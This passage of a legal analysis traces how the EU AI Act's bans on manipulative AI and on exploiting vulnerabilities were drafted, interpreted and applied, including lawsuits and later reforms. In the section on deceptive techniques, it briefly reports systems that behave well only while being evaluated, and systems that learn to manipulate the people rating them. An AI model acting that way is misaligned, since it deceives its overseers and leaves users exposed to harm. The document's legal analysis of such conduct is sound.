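Taylor Wessing's *AI Act*, a law firm's table from February 2024, shows the agreed version of both clauses. The manipulation clause includes Parliament's added techniques, its decision test, its coverage of groups and its requirement of significant harm, but not its exception for therapy. The vulnerability clause protects individuals and requires significant harm, as Parliament wanted, but uses the Council's closed list of age, disability and "a specific social or economic situation", which omits personality traits. A gambling app that exploits a customer's tendency to chase losses is therefore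 outside the vulnerability clause unless his debts count as such a situation. The manipulation clause might still apply, but only if the app uses one of the banned techniques.

In February 2024 the manipulation clause still required harm to be "likely", while the vulnerability clause required it to be "reasonably likely". The Act published that July uses "reasonably likely" in both. Parliament had approved the law in March and the Council in May.

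### What recital 29 adds

Recital 29 of the final Act explains both clauses and keeps most of the Council's recital 16. It describes significant harm as including sufficiently important adverse effects on physical or psychological health or financial interests.

The final recital replaces the Council's phrase "other subliminal techniques", which supported Bermúdez and colleagues' broad definition of "subliminal", with "other manipulative or deceptive techniques". This change favours the narrow meaning of "subliminal" and leaves visible manipulation to be covered by the words that Parliament added. The recital also recognises that people can be aware of a technique and still be deceived by it, so telling users about a manipulative technique, as Grady had proposed, would not be enough to make it lawful.

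The negotiators followed the Council's approach to medicine, stating in a recital that the bans should not affect lawful treatment, such as psychological therapy or physical rehabilitation, that follows medical standards. Parliament's consent requirement remains only as an example of what the law and those standards may require. The recital is broader than Parliament's exception because it covers both clauses and every technique, but it is legally weaker because a recital cannot create an exception. This weakness should rarely matter in practice, because treatment that helps patients does not usually cause them significant harm.

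The recital similarly assures businesses that common and legitimate commercial practices, for example in advertising, are not "in themselves" harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. This answers Ireland's concern about ordinary persuasion. But the law they must comply with includes the AI Act itself, so the recital does not protect an advert that breaches Article 5. The assurance is more useful as a warning to regulators that personalised or emotional advertising does not by itself prove a breach.

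### The four texts compared

| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique (manipulation clause) | Subliminal | Subliminal, which the recital explains broadly | Subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive | As Parliament |
| Intent | Must aim to distort behaviour | Aim or effect | Aim or effect | Aim or effect |
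| Decision test (manipulation clause) | None | None | Impaired ability to make an informed decision, leading to a different decision | As Parliament |
| Harm | Physical or psychological, caused or likely | Physical or psychological, caused or reasonably likely | Significant, caused or likely | Significant, caused or reasonably likely |
| Vulnerabilities | Age, physical or mental disability | Age, disability, specific social or economic situation | Open list, including personality traits and social or economic situation | As Council |

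## How the ban has been read and applied since 2025

Both clauses have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) two days later. The Guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Paul Weiss nonetheless predicts in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* that authorities and courts will find them persuasive.

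Authorities have been able to impose fines only since 2 August 2025. The Guidelines became available in all the EU's official languages four days earlier, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. National market surveillance authorities, which also deal with unsafe products, enforce the ban on their own initiative or after a complaint.

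The Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly, partly because they carry the Act's highest fines. But it reads several terms broadly itself, so the requirement of significant harm is the main limit on the bans' scope.

### Which techniques count

The Commission reads the manipulation clause as covering subliminal techniques, purposefully manipulative techniques and deceptive techniques, any one of which is enough.

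The Commission's definition of a subliminal technique is very close to the broad one that Bermúdez and colleagues proposed in 2023, so a stimulus that people can see may count if they don't realise how it influences them. This is somewhat at odds with recital 29, which covers visible manipulation under the wording that Parliament added. Most of the Commission's examples are traditional, such as images flashed too quickly to notice, but they also include drawing someone's attention to one thing so that they miss another, which a web page can do with a visible button.

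Manipulative techniques are those that are designed or objectively aim to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy. They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's circumstances. The Commission's examples include background sounds that make users anxious and persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data. Dark patterns on online platforms also count if they are likely to cause significant harm. Including them restores part of the ban on choice architectures in the Commission's leaked draft.

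Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. One example is a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. A less obvious example is a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, stops its undesired behaviour, and resumes it afterwards. The clause can apply to such a system because it covers harm to people other than those deceived. The evaluators approve a system they would otherwise have rejected, and its users are harmed.

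Chatbots also produce falsehoods by mistake, called hallucinations. The Commission would generally not treat these as a deceptive technique, particularly if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and the system is not intended for or deployed in sensitive areas such as health, education and elections. This last condition is difficult for general-purpose chatbots to meet, since many people ask them about their health. The Commission leaves open whether a provider can meet it just by telling users not to ask such questions.

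### How a technique can be "purposefully" manipulative by accident

The manipulation clause bans "purposefully manipulative" techniques, but it also applies where the distortion of behaviour is only an effect. One way to reconcile these words is to require that a company chose the technique on purpose, whether or not it wanted the result. A game studio that deliberately uses AI to time near misses, so that players keep spending, would then meet the test even if it never wanted anyone to lose their savings.

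The European Commission goes further and holds that no human needs to intend the manipulation. A system may learn manipulative techniques from examples in its training data, or because manipulating the people who rate its answers earns it better ratings. The Commission argues that the purpose can then be the system's own, because the Act's definition of an AI system allows for implicit as well as explicit objectives.

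Its example is a well-being chatbot that encourages some users to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban applies, whatever the provider intended, if the provider could reasonably expect users to follow the advice and suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack, and took no suitable precautions. The ban does not cover "merely incidental" manipulation, as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures against any reasonably likely significant harm.

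This answer relies on precautions, which have little to do with purpose. Two chatbots could give identical advice, and only the one whose maker had skipped the safety tests would count as purposefully manipulative. This is in effect a negligence rule, which may be sensible but is hard to find in the word "purposefully". A company facing a large fine could argue that the word should keep its ordinary meaning and quote the Commission's own call for a narrow reading. The Commission also applies "purposefully" only to manipulative techniques, although the word more naturally modifies both adjectives in the phrase "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".

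If authorities had to prove what a company's staff had in mind, the ban would be much harder to enforce. The intent requirement that the Council began removing in 2021 would largely return, at least for manipulative techniques, and the ban would not cover systems that learn to manipulate without anyone's instruction. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the final text better than it fits the wording, and the Court of Justice could reasonably decide either way.

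### From distorted behaviour to significant harm

An authority must next show that the technique materially distorts behaviour by substantially reducing people's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission makes this easier to prove by borrowing a test from consumer law, under which the technique need only be likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the targeted group. If a system tailors its approach to each person, the authority may consider a specific individual instead.

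In the Commission's 2021 example of the inaudible sound, an authority would therefore not have to prove that a particular driver would have stopped on a particular night. The wording only partly supports this approach, because "reasonably likely" in the clause refers to the harm, not the distortion.

The Commission has a demanding idea of an informed decision, which includes knowing how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour, much as Franklin, Tomei and Gorman suggested in 2023.

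The harm must also be significant. The Commission's factors for judging this are severity, cumulative effects, scale, the vulnerability of those affected, and how long the harm lasts and whether it can be reversed. Bruises and temporary discomfort are normally too minor. The number of victims matters, but the effect on each individual must be "material and significant". The ban would therefore probably not cover a video game that manipulates a million players into spending €5 each.

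The Commission also accepts manipulation that benefits people. It gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and considers that the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. Access Now had argued in 2021 that distorting someone's behaviour violates their dignity even if they benefit. Under the Commission's reading, the ban covers such distortion only if significant harm is also likely.

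Finally, there must be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. A provider is not responsible for outside factors that it could neither control nor reasonably foresee, such as events in a user's private life that lead to depression. In recital 29, this limit applies only to whether an intention to distort behaviour may be assumed. The Commission applies it to causation, which gives companies a defence even where their intentions are irrelevant.

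The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a privacy think tank, concludes in its *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that these conditions set a high threshold with "some highly subjective elements". One is whether a technique has affected how someone forms values and opinions. FPF adds that a system that doesn't meet the ban's threshold is still "highly likely" to be high-risk under the Act. That claim seems too optimistic, because an ordinary shopping chatbot, for example, is not on the Act's high-risk list.

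### A soft drink, a loan and a debt

The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent, gives accurate information and leaves people free to evaluate it. Personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself, and complying with data protection and consumer law counts in a company's favour. But the Commission considers it manipulative to secretly infer consumers' emotions and offer them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Much advertising falls between these descriptions, because few advertisers explain how they choose their targets and few can detect a customer's mood.

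A useful test of the ban is the Future of Life Institute's 2022 example of a system that infers that someone is thirsty and shows them an advert for a soft drink. The 2021 text would not have banned this, because a visible advert is not a subliminal technique and one soft drink is unlikely to cause physical or psychological harm.

Under the final Act, the hidden inference may well make the technique manipulative. The advert probably doesn't impair anyone's ability to decide, because being thirsty is a good reason to buy a drink. But an authority would not need to settle that, since neither the drink nor its price does significant harm. The institute's own example is therefore still legal, even though the Act includes much of the wider wording the institute wanted.

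Suppose the system instead detects that someone is anxious late at night and offers them a very expensive loan. The 2021 text would not have covered the financial loss. Under the final Act, a ruinous loan can be significant harm, so the case would probably depend on whether the system distorted the borrower's behaviour. If the advert clearly states the interest rate and the repayments, the lender will argue that the borrower made an informed decision. The authority would have to show that the timing still impaired the borrower's judgement. The lender's data on when people accept such offers might be the best evidence.

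The authority's case is easier to prove if the system selects people because they are already deeply in debt. The European Commission accepts that over-indebtedness, even if temporary, may count as a "specific social or economic situation", so the vulnerability clause could apply. The authority would then not have to prove that the system used a manipulative technique or impaired people's ability to make an informed decision. It would still have to show that the system exploited the debt, materially distorted behaviour and was at least reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Commission gives a similar example of a system that targets adverts for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes who are in dire financial situations.

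This reading also helps a salaried gambler with large debts, whose position under recital 29 was uncertain. The Commission excludes loneliness from the vulnerability clause because anyone may experience it, so a borrower whose only weakness is loneliness would have to rely on the manipulation clause.

### The first lawsuits

A Dutch foundation, SOMI, invoked the ban within days. Its lawyers, Spirit Legal, argued in *Class Actions Filed Against TikTok and X in Germany* (2025), dated 5 February, that TikTok manipulates young users through addictive design and personalised recommendations, and so falls under the ban. SOMI also relied on data protection law and the Digital Services Act. It wanted TikTok to end the practices and pay between €500 and €2,000 per user. TikTok has about 20 million users in Germany, so compensating all of them would cost between €10 billion and €40 billion.

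The Guidelines give the claim under the AI Act some support. The Commission's examples of harmful exploitation include systems that use addictive reward schedules to keep young users dependent. But the Commission distinguishes these from legitimate efforts to keep users engaged, and SOMI would have to link TikTok's design to significant harm. The ban was also only three days old when SOMI sued, so it could hardly justify damages for earlier years. It better supports the demand that TikTok change its practices.

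SOMI sued Meta in Germany a year later, partly over the "addictive design" of its AI chatbot. According to MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026), the foundation alleged breaches of data protection law, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. MLex does not name the AI Act.

Other laws can be easier to use against manipulation. As FPF points out, the data protection rules on fairness apply without the AI Act's high thresholds. Ireland's data protection authority has found that TikTok broke these rules by nudging children towards public settings, and TikTok is challenging the finding at the Court of Justice.

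### What the Digital Omnibus added

The Act requires the Commission to assess every year whether the list of bans needs changing, but the 2026 additions came from negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, a bill meant mainly to simplify the Act and postpone some of its duties. Spain proposed a new prohibition in the Council. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Ireland supported banning AI systems that enable people to generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate content.

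Belgium and Slovenia also supported Spain's aim, although Slovenia warned against duplicating existing law. Finland opposed adding prohibitions because they could delay the bill and make the rules less predictable. All four governments' general comments on Article 5 concerned the new ban on non-consensual sexual content, not the two manipulation clauses. By June, Belgium was calling that ban a condition of its support, according to a statement in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

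The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the new bans apply from 2 December, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They cover AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people.

The Commission had already listed the generation of child sexual abuse material as an example under the vulnerability clause. The example fit awkwardly because the clause depends on material distortion of behaviour, and a system can create an abusive image of a child without changing the child's behaviour. A separate ban covers the practice without stretching the meaning of material distortion.

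### What the Digital Fairness Act would cover

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a directly applicable regulation. The proposal would prohibit businesses from designing or operating online interfaces in ways "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Digital Services Act has a similar rule, but it applies only to online platforms and exempts practices that consumer or data protection law already covers.

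The new rule would not require significant harm, so it could apply to the game that takes €5 from each of a million players if the game's interface manipulates them. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and it would apply only a year after entering into force.

The proposal also takes a wider view of vulnerability and covers, besides age, disability and credulity, any "specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. This could include a recent bereavement and perhaps severe loneliness. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances. They also note that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision". That would help with endless scrolling,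 which the AI Act's decision test handles badly. They defer the question of whether the proposal adequately protects consumers in relation to AI agents.

Its rules on personalised advertising are narrower. They would ban targeting based on profiling if the business knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the targeting uses sensitive data, such as health data. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a more general ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the article on advertising omits it. That article would therefore not cover the lender who targets people in debt unless he used sensitive data, though the general rules on unfair practices could still apply.

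The proposal, like the directive it would replace, would protect people only as consumers, not as workers or voters. FPF gives the example of an AI system that manipulates a surgeon into operating one way rather than another. Existing consumer law does not cover that decision, but the AI Act's manipulation clause could if the patient is likely to suffer significant harm.
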